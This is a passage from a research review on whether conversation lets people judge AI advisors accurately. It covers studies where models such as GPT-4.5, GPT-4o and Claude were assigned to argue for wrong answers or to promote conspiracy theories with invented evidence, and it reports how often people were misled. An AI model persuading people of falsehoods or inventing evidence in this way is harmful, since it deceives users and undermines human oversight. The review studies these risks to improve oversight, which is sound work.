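*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared discussing a question with a model to seeing only the model's answer, which the experiments above did not do. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mainly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI advisor instructed to argue for a particular answer. They could talk for up to five minutes and could stop after two replies. Other participants saw only a one-line hint stating the advisor's answer.

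The clearest harm came on the final question, which the researchers chose because the participant had answered it correctly and with great confidence. The advisor, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, always argued for the wrong answer. It changed the participant's mind in 42% of conversations, while the hint did so 17% of the time.

The figures below on the earlier questions are for participants who disagreed with the advisor and didn't learn the right answer afterwards.

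| | Persuaded of a right answer | Persuaded of a wrong answer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line hint | 25% | 32% | −0.2 |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 0.9 |

Conversation made people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but it raised their acceptance of right answers far more. The persuasion view predicts the first effect, and the view that questioning exposes errors predicts that people would get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, conversation was compared with a hint that gave no reasons. A single written explanation might have produced the same improvement, so we can't attribute it to the participants' questions.

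The benefit also depended on what people already believed. Pooling their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that models had an advantage of about 17 percentage points when arguing for the truth if the person began 90% confident in their own answer, because people who were confident and right were harder to mislead. At 50% confidence, the advantage was only about one point, so unsure people were about equally easy to move in either direction. This is discouraging for non-expert judges, who usually start out unsure.

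The model's advantage when defending right answers came partly from GPT-4.5 conceding in a small share of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong one. Nearly half of all concessions came from a single puzzle about sourdough. Without the conversations that included a concession, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance. In the last experiment, which used GPT-5 and dropped the puzzles that had caused the most trouble, the model never conceded in 702 conversations. When people disagreed with it, it persuaded them 78% of the time if its answer was right and 63% of the time if it was wrong.

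The number of messages had little to do with how much participants were persuaded. Longer conversations were associated with slightly less persuasion in the second experiment, and there was no relationship in the fourth. Participants could end the conversation themselves, so the weak link in the second experiment may exist only because people who resisted had more to say.

Telling people the right answers mattered much more. Without this feedback, an advisor that had argued for the wrong answer in four straight conversations still persuaded 89% of people on a fifth question they were unsure about. In a separate experiment where people learned the right answer after each conversation, it persuaded 61%. Michael et al. and Bowman et al. also told participants the right answer after each question, which may have helped them learn whom to doubt and what to ask. When developers rely on a judge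 because nobody else knows the answer, they can't give this feedback.

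## Whether conversation moves people toward the truth or toward the speaker

In most research on persuasive AI, researchers give a model a position to argue, often on a political question with no agreed answer, and measure how far people move towards it. These studies therefore can't measure judge accuracy. But they are far larger than the consultancy experiments, and some vary things that those experiments hold fixed, such as how much the model writes in each turn.

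### What conversation adds to a single message

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The models argued for set positions on 707 issues. Participants could stop after two turns or continue for up to ten, and they averaged seven turns over nine minutes. The study measured the effect of a conversation as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

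Some participants read a single 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversations moved people roughly 10 points, compared with roughly 7 for messages by the same model. The difference was 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The conversations contained much more text than the message, so this comparison can't separate the persuasive effect of the back-and-forth from that of the extra information. The rest of the study suggests that information accounts for much of the difference.

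Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in about 91,000 conversations. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions they tested, and 75% among models that AI companies had trained for release.

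Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasiveness rose. When the newer of two versions of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. At those rates, a person would encounter nine or ten inaccurate claims out of 25, compared with about two out of 10.

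Selecting replies for persuasiveness had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers trained a model to predict belief change and used it at every turn to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts, much as Khan and colleagues did with their consultants. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

But false claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told a Llama model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims but persuaded people no better. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that more false ones increased persuasion. The extra errors may be a by-product of making more claims.

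### The same number of turns with less information

A later experiment comes closer to separating the effect of more turns from the effect of more information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected 18,978 text conversations in which an AI model or a person tried to change someone's mind, mostly about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and earned bonuses for doing well against the AI. The AI still moved people 6.0 points further than the debaters did.

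The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. Finally, when the researchers limited the AI to replies about as long as the debaters' and made it wait about as long before sending them, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

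| Persuader | Words per reply | Delay before reply | Average turns | Movement towards the persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 6.5 | About 14 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 6.4 | About 10 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.7 | About 10 points |

The restriction cut the text in a typical conversation from roughly 1,900 words to 350 and the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12. The number of turns barely changed, yet the AI lost about 30% of its persuasive effect. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the restricted AI in nearly two fewer turns. We would expect neither result if the number of turns were the main source of persuasion.

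This doesn't show that extra turns have no effect, because the researchers didn't vary the number of turns. People could end the conversation after the second turn. When each reply is capped at 55 words, a persuader can bring in more information only by taking more turns, so extra turns could matter a great deal, but mainly because they add material. These results suggest that extra turns would matter much less under a fixed total word limit, like the one Khan and colleagues used.

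The restriction also changed both the length and the speed of replies. A person who waits a minute and a half for a short reply has more time to think of objections than one who gets 294 words instantly. The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, to only four or five. They matched the restricted AI with fewer than half as many claims, perhaps because they chose them better.

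Still, the number of claims predicted persuasion well across the 13 groups of conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues compared. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds about as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40. If this also holds within a single conversation, each new turn will persuade less than the one before, unless the replies keep getting longer.

People seemed unable to screen out false claims, which is more worrying for a judge. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. People's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

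In a follow-up survey, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading does little to protect judges, who usually have to decide straight away.

### When the model argues for something false

We can't use political opinions to test whether a good case beats a bad one. Conspiracy theories are more useful for this because most of them are false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 Turbo, and their belief in it fell by about 20%. This could mean that dialogue helps people see the truth, or only that it moves them toward whatever the model argues for.

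In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with a belief between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants sent four or five messages on average. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments false, so the set-up resembles consultancy with an assigned answer.

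| Model and instruction | Rise in belief when the model promotes the theory | Fall in belief when the model debunks it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, may invent evidence | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o, may invent evidence | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, must be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, may invent evidence | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
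| Gemini 3 Pro, may invent evidence | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4, may invent evidence | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

When the models were allowed to invent evidence, they had no consistent advantage when arguing for the truth. If GPT-4o without safeguards argued each side half the time, as a consultant does in most experiments, average belief in the theories would rise by less than one point. Individuals' beliefs would shift a lot, but about as far away from the truth as towards it.

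In the first experiment, large shifts in belief were more common toward the truth, which the averages don't show. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promotion mostly persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a minority to give it up almost entirely. If a judge changes a verdict only after a large shift in belief, the truth could have an advantage in verdicts that doesn't appear in average belief.

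People's impressions of the model did not help them judge whether it was leading them toward the truth. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it was promoting a theory than when it was debunking one. They thought it equally unbiased in both roles.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced the effect of promotion by about two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Promotion weakened partly because, in about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to and often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's.

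A model that sticks to true statements can still mislead people. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments, nearly as much as in the average conversation.

Training can make a larger difference. In the fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same permission to invent evidence as the other models, but when told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points. Such training protects people from someone who misuses an honest model, but it doesn't help a judge find out whether a model is honest.

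Belief created in this way was also easy to reverse. After the first experiment, the researchers told people who had talked to a promoting model that it might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to a debunking model also had a correction conversation, and their belief stayed lower. So the correction didn't simply make people distrust everything they had heard.

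This test was unusually favourable to correction because participants knew that the first model might have deceived them, and the second model could read both the earlier conversation and the first model's instructions. A judge still questioning a consultant has neither advantage.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people who would post in support of the theory by about 24 percentage points. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised it by about 9 points, though those increases could be due to chance. A judge who has to put a verdict on record might show similar caution, but nobody in these experiments had to defend a decision.

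### When in a conversation people change their minds

Measuring belief only before and after a conversation can't show which turns changed it. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built a system called PersuasionTrace that asks people for their belief after every message from the model. They collected 255 dialogues with GPT-5, most of them fixed at four turns. GPT-5 argued against whatever view the person leaned towards, was allowed to lie, and was limited to 300 characters per message.

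The turn-by-turn analysis uses 84 of these dialogues, all about the statement "Social media are making people stupid". It sorts the participants into two groups. The 44 people in one group barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position. The 40 in the other moved a long way early on, drifted partly back, and then settled about 44 points closer. The average shift across everyone was 23 points, but hardly anyone moved by close to that amount.

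Here the later turns seem to have given some people time to recover from the early ones. If further turns mainly gave a persuader more chances to win, we would expect belief to keep rising with each message. The recovery came after only four replies of 300 characters, about 200 words in total, which is less than one average reply from the unrestricted AI in the contest with the debaters.

I would not put much weight on the exact pattern, because it comes from a single statement that has no right answer. Asking people for a rating after every message may itself lead them to settle on one. People who agreed more strongly at the start were also more likely to be in the group that moved, and they had more room to lower their ratings. Some of their early movement might have happened whatever GPT-5 wrote, because extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the next time.

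Longer conversations show a similar decline. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 people and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Two-thirds debated the topic with GPT-4o, which began on the opposite side, for at least ten minutes and five messages. Another model then read the transcripts and labelled each change of stance by either side. The share of turns in which people changed their stance fell by about 1.6 percentage points with every further turn, and changes were uncommon from turn 21 onwards.

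The decline has at least two possible explanations. People may run out of reasons to change their minds, or those who change their minds easily may leave early, so mostly stubborn people remain in the late turns. Jiang and colleagues let participants continue as long as they liked after the minimum, so their figures can't distinguish between the two. In the dialogues that Moore and colleagues analysed, everyone took four turns, which avoids this problem but can't show what happens at turn ten.

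The final opinions are harder to reconcile with the large British study. People who debated GPT-4o changed their rating by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale, or 0.93 if the model had personal information about them. People who read a static statement changed theirs by 0.75, and the differences were not significant. But this comparison was much smaller than the British study, and its control group had ten minutes to reflect and could search the web. It also counted changes in either direction, so it doesn't measure how far people moved towards the model's position.

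GPT-4o's stated opinion changed more than the participants' opinions did. By the end, it had moved between 1.2 and 1.5 points on the same scale, usually towards the participant's view. A long dialogue may therefore shift the persuader instead of the listener. That would help a judge who rightly doubts a wrong answer. But a model that gives way to whoever it is talking to would also abandon a right answer when the judge wrongly doubts it, so judges would not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

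Two other findings fit the idea that persuasion doesn't simply build up over a conversation. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people's convictions resisted change even after repeated exposure to AI arguments. Jones and colleagues also found little link between persuasion and the number of messages. On the present evidence, opinions shift mostly early in a conversation, so a misleading opening is more dangerous than a misleading tenth reply. None of these studies shows whether people drift back to their earlier views more often when the model was wrong.

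### Why people may not push back

The case for longer questioning assumes that people use the extra turns to test what they hear. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung suggesting that people do this less when they think they are talking to an AI. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were led to believe that their partner was a chatbot, and others that it was another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's initial view.

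People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said this was because it had no real opinions or its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in trying to persuade it. When they stopped defending their own view, they became more open to the opposing one.

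This is a reason not to treat the number of turns as a measure of scrutiny. If a person replies "interesting, go on", the model just continues its speech. A judge has a motive to challenge the consultant that these participants lacked, because a challenge can test the answer even if the consultant won't change its position. The effect may therefore be weaker in consultancy, but nobody seems to have tested this.

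People arguing less can't easily explain all of the AI's advantage over the debaters, because the researchers in that experiment didn't tell people whether their partner was human. However, an instant 294-word reply must have made some of them suspect an AI.

Conversation may also raise trust through its style. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether people more readily believe an AI system that sounds conversational. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, 477 people each sent one question to what they thought was a new health assistant. The assistant gave a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, in a more or less conversational style. People found the false answers more credible when the style was more conversational. Sundar suggests that such replies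 seem tailored to the person's question.

The researchers also showed some participants a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, or had to click it before continuing, and the rest had neither the icon nor the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, so the icon alone wasn't enough. When checking was optional, nearly half of the participants did it.

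Each person asked only one question, so the experiment tests style and can't show what further turns would do. It does show that a conversational tone can raise trust before any real conversation. The button gave people something close to a check, but those who chose to click it may already have been more sceptical. Because the assistant was always wrong, the experiment can't show whether checking helped people tell right answers from wrong ones or only lowered their trust.

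### From opinions to verdicts

People can have good reason to move toward a speaker. Someone who hears several accurate facts about a housing policy for the first time, for example, may be right to change their rating by ten points. Most of the political questions have no answer key, so we can't check whether the change was an improvement. The conspiracy experiments largely avoid this problem, but their participants started with theories they had chosen and already found partly believable, rather than with two unfamiliar answers to a question about a story.

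It is also hard to tell from an average shift how many decisions would change. One figure from the contest with the debaters is closer to a verdict. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. Judges in consultancy usually begin near an even split, so a smaller shift could decide their verdict.

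Few of these studies can isolate the effect of an extra turn. Costello and colleagues let people stop early, as did Hackenburg and colleagues in both of their studies, so the people who continued may differ from those who left. The same problem arises with judges who choose when to stop.

The participants also had little reason to look for the model's mistakes. They earned their fee whatever they ended up believing, and most of them had no source text to check. MIT Sloan describes a study of Boston Consulting Group consultants who did have a reason, because they were trying to validate a language model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they challenged the model, the harder it defended its original answer. In the debates about controversial topics, GPT-4o instead shifted towards the person's view. A judge can't learn much from either reaction unless the model holds firm more often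 when it is right. MIT Sloan advises checking the model's output outside the chat.

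## What interviews between people show about asking more questions

Unlike most of the persuasion experiments, interview studies can usually check judgments against a known outcome, such as a student's later grade, a new employee's job performance, or whether the suspect in a staged theft did it. This research is also much older than language models, so psychologists have had time to criticise some of the main findings and try to repeat them.

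### How long an observer needs to watch

*Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) pooled 38 results from studies in which people saw or heard someone for no more than five minutes. The observers rated the person on qualities such as warmth or honesty. Researchers compared these ratings with an outcome, such as whether the person was lying, how well a teacher taught, or whether a doctor succeeded in referring alcoholic patients for treatment. The average correlation was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

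Longer observation didn't help.

| Time observed | Under 30 s | 30–60 s | 1–2 min | 2–3 min | 3–4 min | 4–5 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The 0.24 comes from a single result, and the six groups show no significant trend. Observers who had less than half a minute did about as well as those who had four or five minutes.

But these figures overstate how accurate one person working alone would usually be, because they measure how closely the observers' combined ratings matched the outcome. The median study had 37 observers, and combining their ratings cancels out many individual mistakes.

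*Capturing Behavior in Small Doses* (Murphy and Hall, 2021) points out another weakness in the comparison of lengths. The studies with short clips also differed from those with long clips in the people they filmed and the outcomes they predicted, and either difference could hide an effect of length. Experiments that varied the length within a single study have had mixed results. Blackman and Funder found that people judged personality more accurately after 25–30 minutes of video than after 5–10. Letzring and colleagues found that people were no more accurate after three hours of interaction than after 50 minutes. Carney and colleagues used clips ranging from five seconds to five minutes and found that longer clips helped people judge extraversion and conscientiousness but not neuroticism or openness.

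Only one of these experiments used written material, and it is perhaps the closest to a chat with a model. Hall and colleagues gave readers growing portions of students' two-page personal narratives and asked them to judge the writers' personalities. More text improved the judgments of extraversion, agreeableness and openness. Readers judged neuroticism less accurately from the complete narrative than from any partial version, because the last fifth of the text contained nothing useful for judging it.

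Longer job interviews also seem to help little. An earlier meta-analysis had found that longer interviews predicted job performance less well than shorter ones. Thorsteinson (2018), in *A meta‐analysis of interview length on reliability and validity*, used a much larger sample of studies and found no relationship. This is also a comparison between studies, so if employers hold longer interviews for jobs where performance is harder to predict, a real benefit of length could fail to show up in the averages.

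All of this research measures length in minutes or pages, but an interviewer can easily talk for forty minutes without asking anything that would distinguish a good candidate from a bad one.

### Interviews with meaningless answers

In 1979, a change in the law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected them, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews, in which interviewers asked whatever they thought worth asking. Through medical school and a year of further training, these students dropped out no more often than the ones the school had originally chosen, and did about as well in exams and with patients.

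*Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) uses this story to introduce an experiment on whether a free conversation can make a judgment worse. In the experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and predicted that student's grade average for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers saw the student's past grades and were told that these were the best statistical predictor available. Most of them then predicted the grade average of a second student, whom they hadn't met, from the background information alone.

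One group of interviewers could ask anything. A second group could ask only yes-or-no or either-or questions, and the interviewee answered truthfully. A third group had the same restriction, but after a break halfway through, the interviewee secretly began to answer by a meaningless rule. The answer was yes if the last two words of the question began with letters from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. "Do you study every day?" would get a yes, and "Do you study every night?" a no. An interviewer could easily conclude from those two answers that the interviewee works hard and goes to bed early.

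| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Past grades alone, with no human judgment | 0.65 |
| Background information, no interview | 0.61 |
| Background information and an interview (all groups) | 0.31 |
| – any questions allowed | 0.29 |
| – closed questions, true answers | 0.20 |
| – closed questions, meaningless answers after the break | 0.42 |

The interviewers predicted significantly better when they hadn't met the student. The differences between the three kinds of interview could be chance, so interviewers seem to have predicted no worse after meaningless answers than after true ones. The meaningless answers didn't make them less confident either. On a four-point scale, their agreement that the interview had provided valuable information averaged 3.0 after true answers to closed questions, 3.1 after a free conversation and 3.3 after meaningless answers.

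Dana and colleagues give two explanations. One is that people can make a coherent story out of nearly anything, and an interviewer who chooses the next question can keep asking until the story holds together. They describe a job candidate who impressed a panel with her composure after arriving 25 minutes late. She had been given the wrong time and thought she was five minutes early. Nobody on the panel asked about it, although one question would have revealed the mistake. The other explanation is dilution, the idea that irrelevant details weaken the influence of good evidence, in this case the past grades.

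The finding that interviews make predictions worse is less certain. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. Their predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.28 after an interview and 0.26 without one, so watching did no harm. But this result differed from the first experiment mainly because predictions without an interview were much worse. The past grades of the eight new interviewees were also less informative (0.37). Each experiment had so few interviewees that a couple of unusual semesters could make a large difference. When the researchers combined the two experiments and allowed for differences between interviewees, interviews still had a significant negative effect.

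A later preregistered study, *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022), did not find the dilution effect. It gave 796 people a similar task of predicting grades. Some saw only useful information, and others saw useless details as well. The participants did not interview anyone, so a live conversation might still distract people in some other way. Dana and colleagues acknowledge that people who have just spent 20 minutes interviewing someone may simply feel that they ought to use what they heard.

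The finding about confidence looks more robust, because it appeared in both experiments. After the second one, the researchers told the students that half the recordings contained meaningless answers and asked which kind they had seen. Of the 32 students who had watched a genuine interview, 29 said it was genuine, but 19 of the 32 who had watched a meaningless one also said it was genuine. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, so the students could tell the two apart to some extent. They used this ability only after a warning, and even those who guessed correctly had predicted the grades no better than the others.

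People also don't expect to have this problem. In a third study, Dana and colleagues described the first experiment to 169 students and asked which method they would want for making accurate predictions. Most (57%) ranked an interview with random answers above no interview. Someone judging a model therefore has a reason to distrust the feeling that a dialogue has been informative.

### Asking every candidate the same thing

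Employers can also run structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same or similar questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a set standard. Psychologists measure how well each kind works by correlating interview scores with later ratings of job performance.

For many years the standard validity estimates were 0.51 for structured job interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. They came from *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994), a meta-analysis covering 86,311 people, though the estimate for unstructured interviews rested on only nine of its correlations. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added newer studies and lowered both estimates.

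| | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Older estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Revised estimate | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Chance that the better-scoring of two candidates performs better (revised estimate) | 64% | 56% |

The chance in the last row is ½ + arcsin(r)/π for a correlation of r, assuming that scores and performance both follow a normal curve. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

Most of the dispute is about how to correct for range restriction. Employers can measure job performance only for the people they hired, and if they hired based on the interview, those people's interview scores will be bunched near the top. That makes the interview look less useful than it was, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. The older estimates applied an adjustment of about 40% to every study. But many of these studies test people who already have the job and were chosen in some other way, and Sackett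 and colleagues argue that such studies need little or no adjustment. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the revised ranking "flawed and misleading". They object that without the adjustment, a difference between two selection methods may reflect how much each study's range was restricted rather than how well the methods work.

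Structured interviews do better whoever is right about this, because the gap is there before any correction. The uncorrected correlations behind the older estimates were 0.28 for structured interviews and 0.21 for unstructured ones. In Huffcutt and colleagues' newer meta-analysis, which Sackett and colleagues used, they were 0.36 and 0.13, so the size of the gap varies a good deal.

Structure improves an interview without making it longer. It keeps interviewers from just following their first impression and gives them answers they can compare across candidates. A judge could similarly write down the questions, and what would count as a bad answer, before reading the consultant's opening argument. But most answers in a hiring interview are claims the interviewer can't verify. At a correlation of 0.42, an interviewer using a structured interview would still pick the weaker of two candidates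 more than a third of the time.

### Follow-up questions and lies

A candidate is usually trying to look good rather than to get a false statement accepted, so research on lie detection is closer to the case of a dishonest consultant. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, without training or special aids. On average they were right 54% of the time. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies, which gives a d′ of only 0.2.

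People detected lies better when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see the speaker, so the words or voice were apparently more useful than the face. Accuracy above 65% is rare even with short clips of all kinds, as the psychologist Robert Kraut pointed out in 1980. Ambady and Rosenthal accept this but argue that 65% would still be a medium-sized effect by psychology's usual standards.

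Most of these judges couldn't ask questions. In interviews between people, the best-known effect of follow-up questions is to make speakers seem more honest, whether or not they are telling the truth. Communication researchers call this the probing effect. The first explanation was that speakers notice the suspicion behind the questions and take more care to appear sincere. Levine and McCornack (2001), in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect*, tested this with recorded interviews in which the speaker behaved the same way with and without follow-up questions. Viewers still found the questioned speaker more honest, so at least part of the effect must come from the viewers.

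Perhaps people treat questioning as a test and think a speaker has passed after answering several questions without obvious trouble. Zhang and colleagues propose that judges keep a running score. These listeners would raise it after every reply, even to questions that no speaker could fail. Overall accuracy may not show this effect, because the extra truths people accept offset the extra lies.

Taking part in the conversation may add to the problem. Bond and DePaulo found that people tend to regard whoever they are talking to as honest. Buller, Strzyzewski and Hunsaker (1991), in *Interpersonal Deception*, found that people who took part in a conversation were worse at detecting deception than people who observed it. Unlike observers, participants also have to think of the next question, keep the conversation going and stay polite.

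Experienced police officers don't seem to be an exception. In *Police Officers' Lie Detection Accuracy*, Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2004) let experienced officers question mock suspects however they liked. The officers detected lies no better than chance, and no better than officers who watched the recordings. Similarly, Khan and colleagues' human judges who questioned the consultant themselves were about as accurate as those who read a finished transcript.

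These experiments are limited because the liars are usually students with little to lose, and they often talk about things nobody could look up, such as whether they like an acquaintance. An interviewer with nothing to check the answers against can only judge by how the speaker sounds. Real investigators catch many lies with documents, witnesses and physical evidence, sometimes days later, and the 54% figure doesn't measure that.

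### Keeping evidence back

Suppose someone has stolen a wallet from a briefcase in a shop, and the police have found a suspect's fingerprints on the briefcase. If an officer mentions the fingerprints first, a guilty suspect can explain them as easily as an innocent one, perhaps by saying they moved the briefcase to reach a shelf. If the officer first asks what the suspect did in the shop and whether they touched any bags, guilty and innocent suspects are likely to answer differently. An innocent suspect has no reason to leave out the briefcase, but a guilty one will be tempted to deny going near it, and the fingerprints will contradict that denial.

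As an invented example, if 70% of guilty suspects and 10% of innocent ones would deny touching the briefcase, a denial multiplies the odds of guilt by seven. Once the officer has revealed the fingerprints, hardly anyone in either group will deny it, so the officer learns almost nothing by asking.

Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues tested this order of questioning in *Detecting Deception via Strategic Disclosure of Evidence* (2005). They staged thefts with 58 mock suspects and recorded interviews in which the interviewer disclosed the evidence either early or late. People who watched an interview with late disclosure judged the suspect correctly 61.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for early disclosure.

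A year later, in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, the same group trained half of 82 police trainees to plan their questions around the evidence and hold it back. Every trainee then interviewed one mock suspect. The trained interviewers were right 85.4% of the time (35 of 41) and the untrained ones 56.1% (23 of 41). Guilty suspects also contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them. The training gave the interviewers no extra facts about the case, but it changed when they used the facts they had and drew out contradictions they could recognise.

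I am cautious about the size of this improvement. Each trainee made a single judgment, half the suspects were guilty, and the evidence was relevant and reliable in every case. A real file may contain a mistaken witness statement, and an innocent suspect may forget having touched a briefcase, which the interviewer would then take as a sign of guilt. The method also works less well when suspects know about it. A guilty suspect who expects hidden evidence can admit every harmless detail and deny only the theft, leaving the interviewer no contradiction to use.

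### Questions that produce useful answers

*Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information Rather Than Passive Behavioral Observation* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports the highest accuracy in this literature. Students played a trivia game for money with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. When the experimenter left the room, the partner suggested looking at the answers. Some students cheated and others didn't, and an expert interviewer then questioned them about it.

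The expert judged all 33 students correctly. In a second experiment, five other experts conducted 89 interviews and correctly judged whether cheating had occurred in 97.8% of them.

The researchers also showed the recordings to untrained students, who had no say in the questions. These students were right 79.1% of the time with the first expert's interviews and 93.6% of the time with a sample from the second set. They were presumably no better at reading people than the thousands of participants who average 54%, so most of the skill must have been in getting answers that even a novice could interpret. A non-expert judge might benefit similarly from questions written by someone else, although the lists of points in *Confirmation bias* brought no such improvement.

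The 54% figure comes from other experiments with other lies, so part of the gap may come from differences between the situations. The experts knew the game, the temptation and the few ways a student could have cheated. They could ask what the partner had said while the experimenter was away, and there are few innocent reasons to answer that evasively. An interviewer who didn't know how the game worked would have had trouble thinking of that question, and a judge who hasn't read the story is usually in the same position.

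### More questions or better comparisons

None of these experiments changed only the number of questions, so they can't show that extra questions don't help, but they do show that interviewers can ask many questions without learning anything. The Carnegie Mellon students asked questions for 20 minutes and did no better when the answers were true than when they were partly random. The police officers who questioned suspects freely could ask as many follow-up questions as they wanted.

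The large improvements came when interviewers could compare an answer with something else, such as fingerprints or close knowledge of how the game worked. This fits the distinction between questions that check an answer and questions that only clarify it. Structured interviews fit less well, because the interviewer usually can't verify the answers and instead compares them with other candidates' answers to the same question. That comparison is weaker than one with the facts, and the benefit is correspondingly modest.

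A judge with a single extra turn could also hold evidence back. Suppose a model has written a program and says that it works. The judge could run it on one unusual input, keep the result private, and ask the model to predict the output rather than explain the program. A wrong prediction would be a warning that the model doesn't understand its own program, whereas a model shown the result first could make up a reason why it is correct. The judge needs to be able to run the program but not to follow the code. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of delayed disclosure in consultancy.

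### Where a model differs from a suspect

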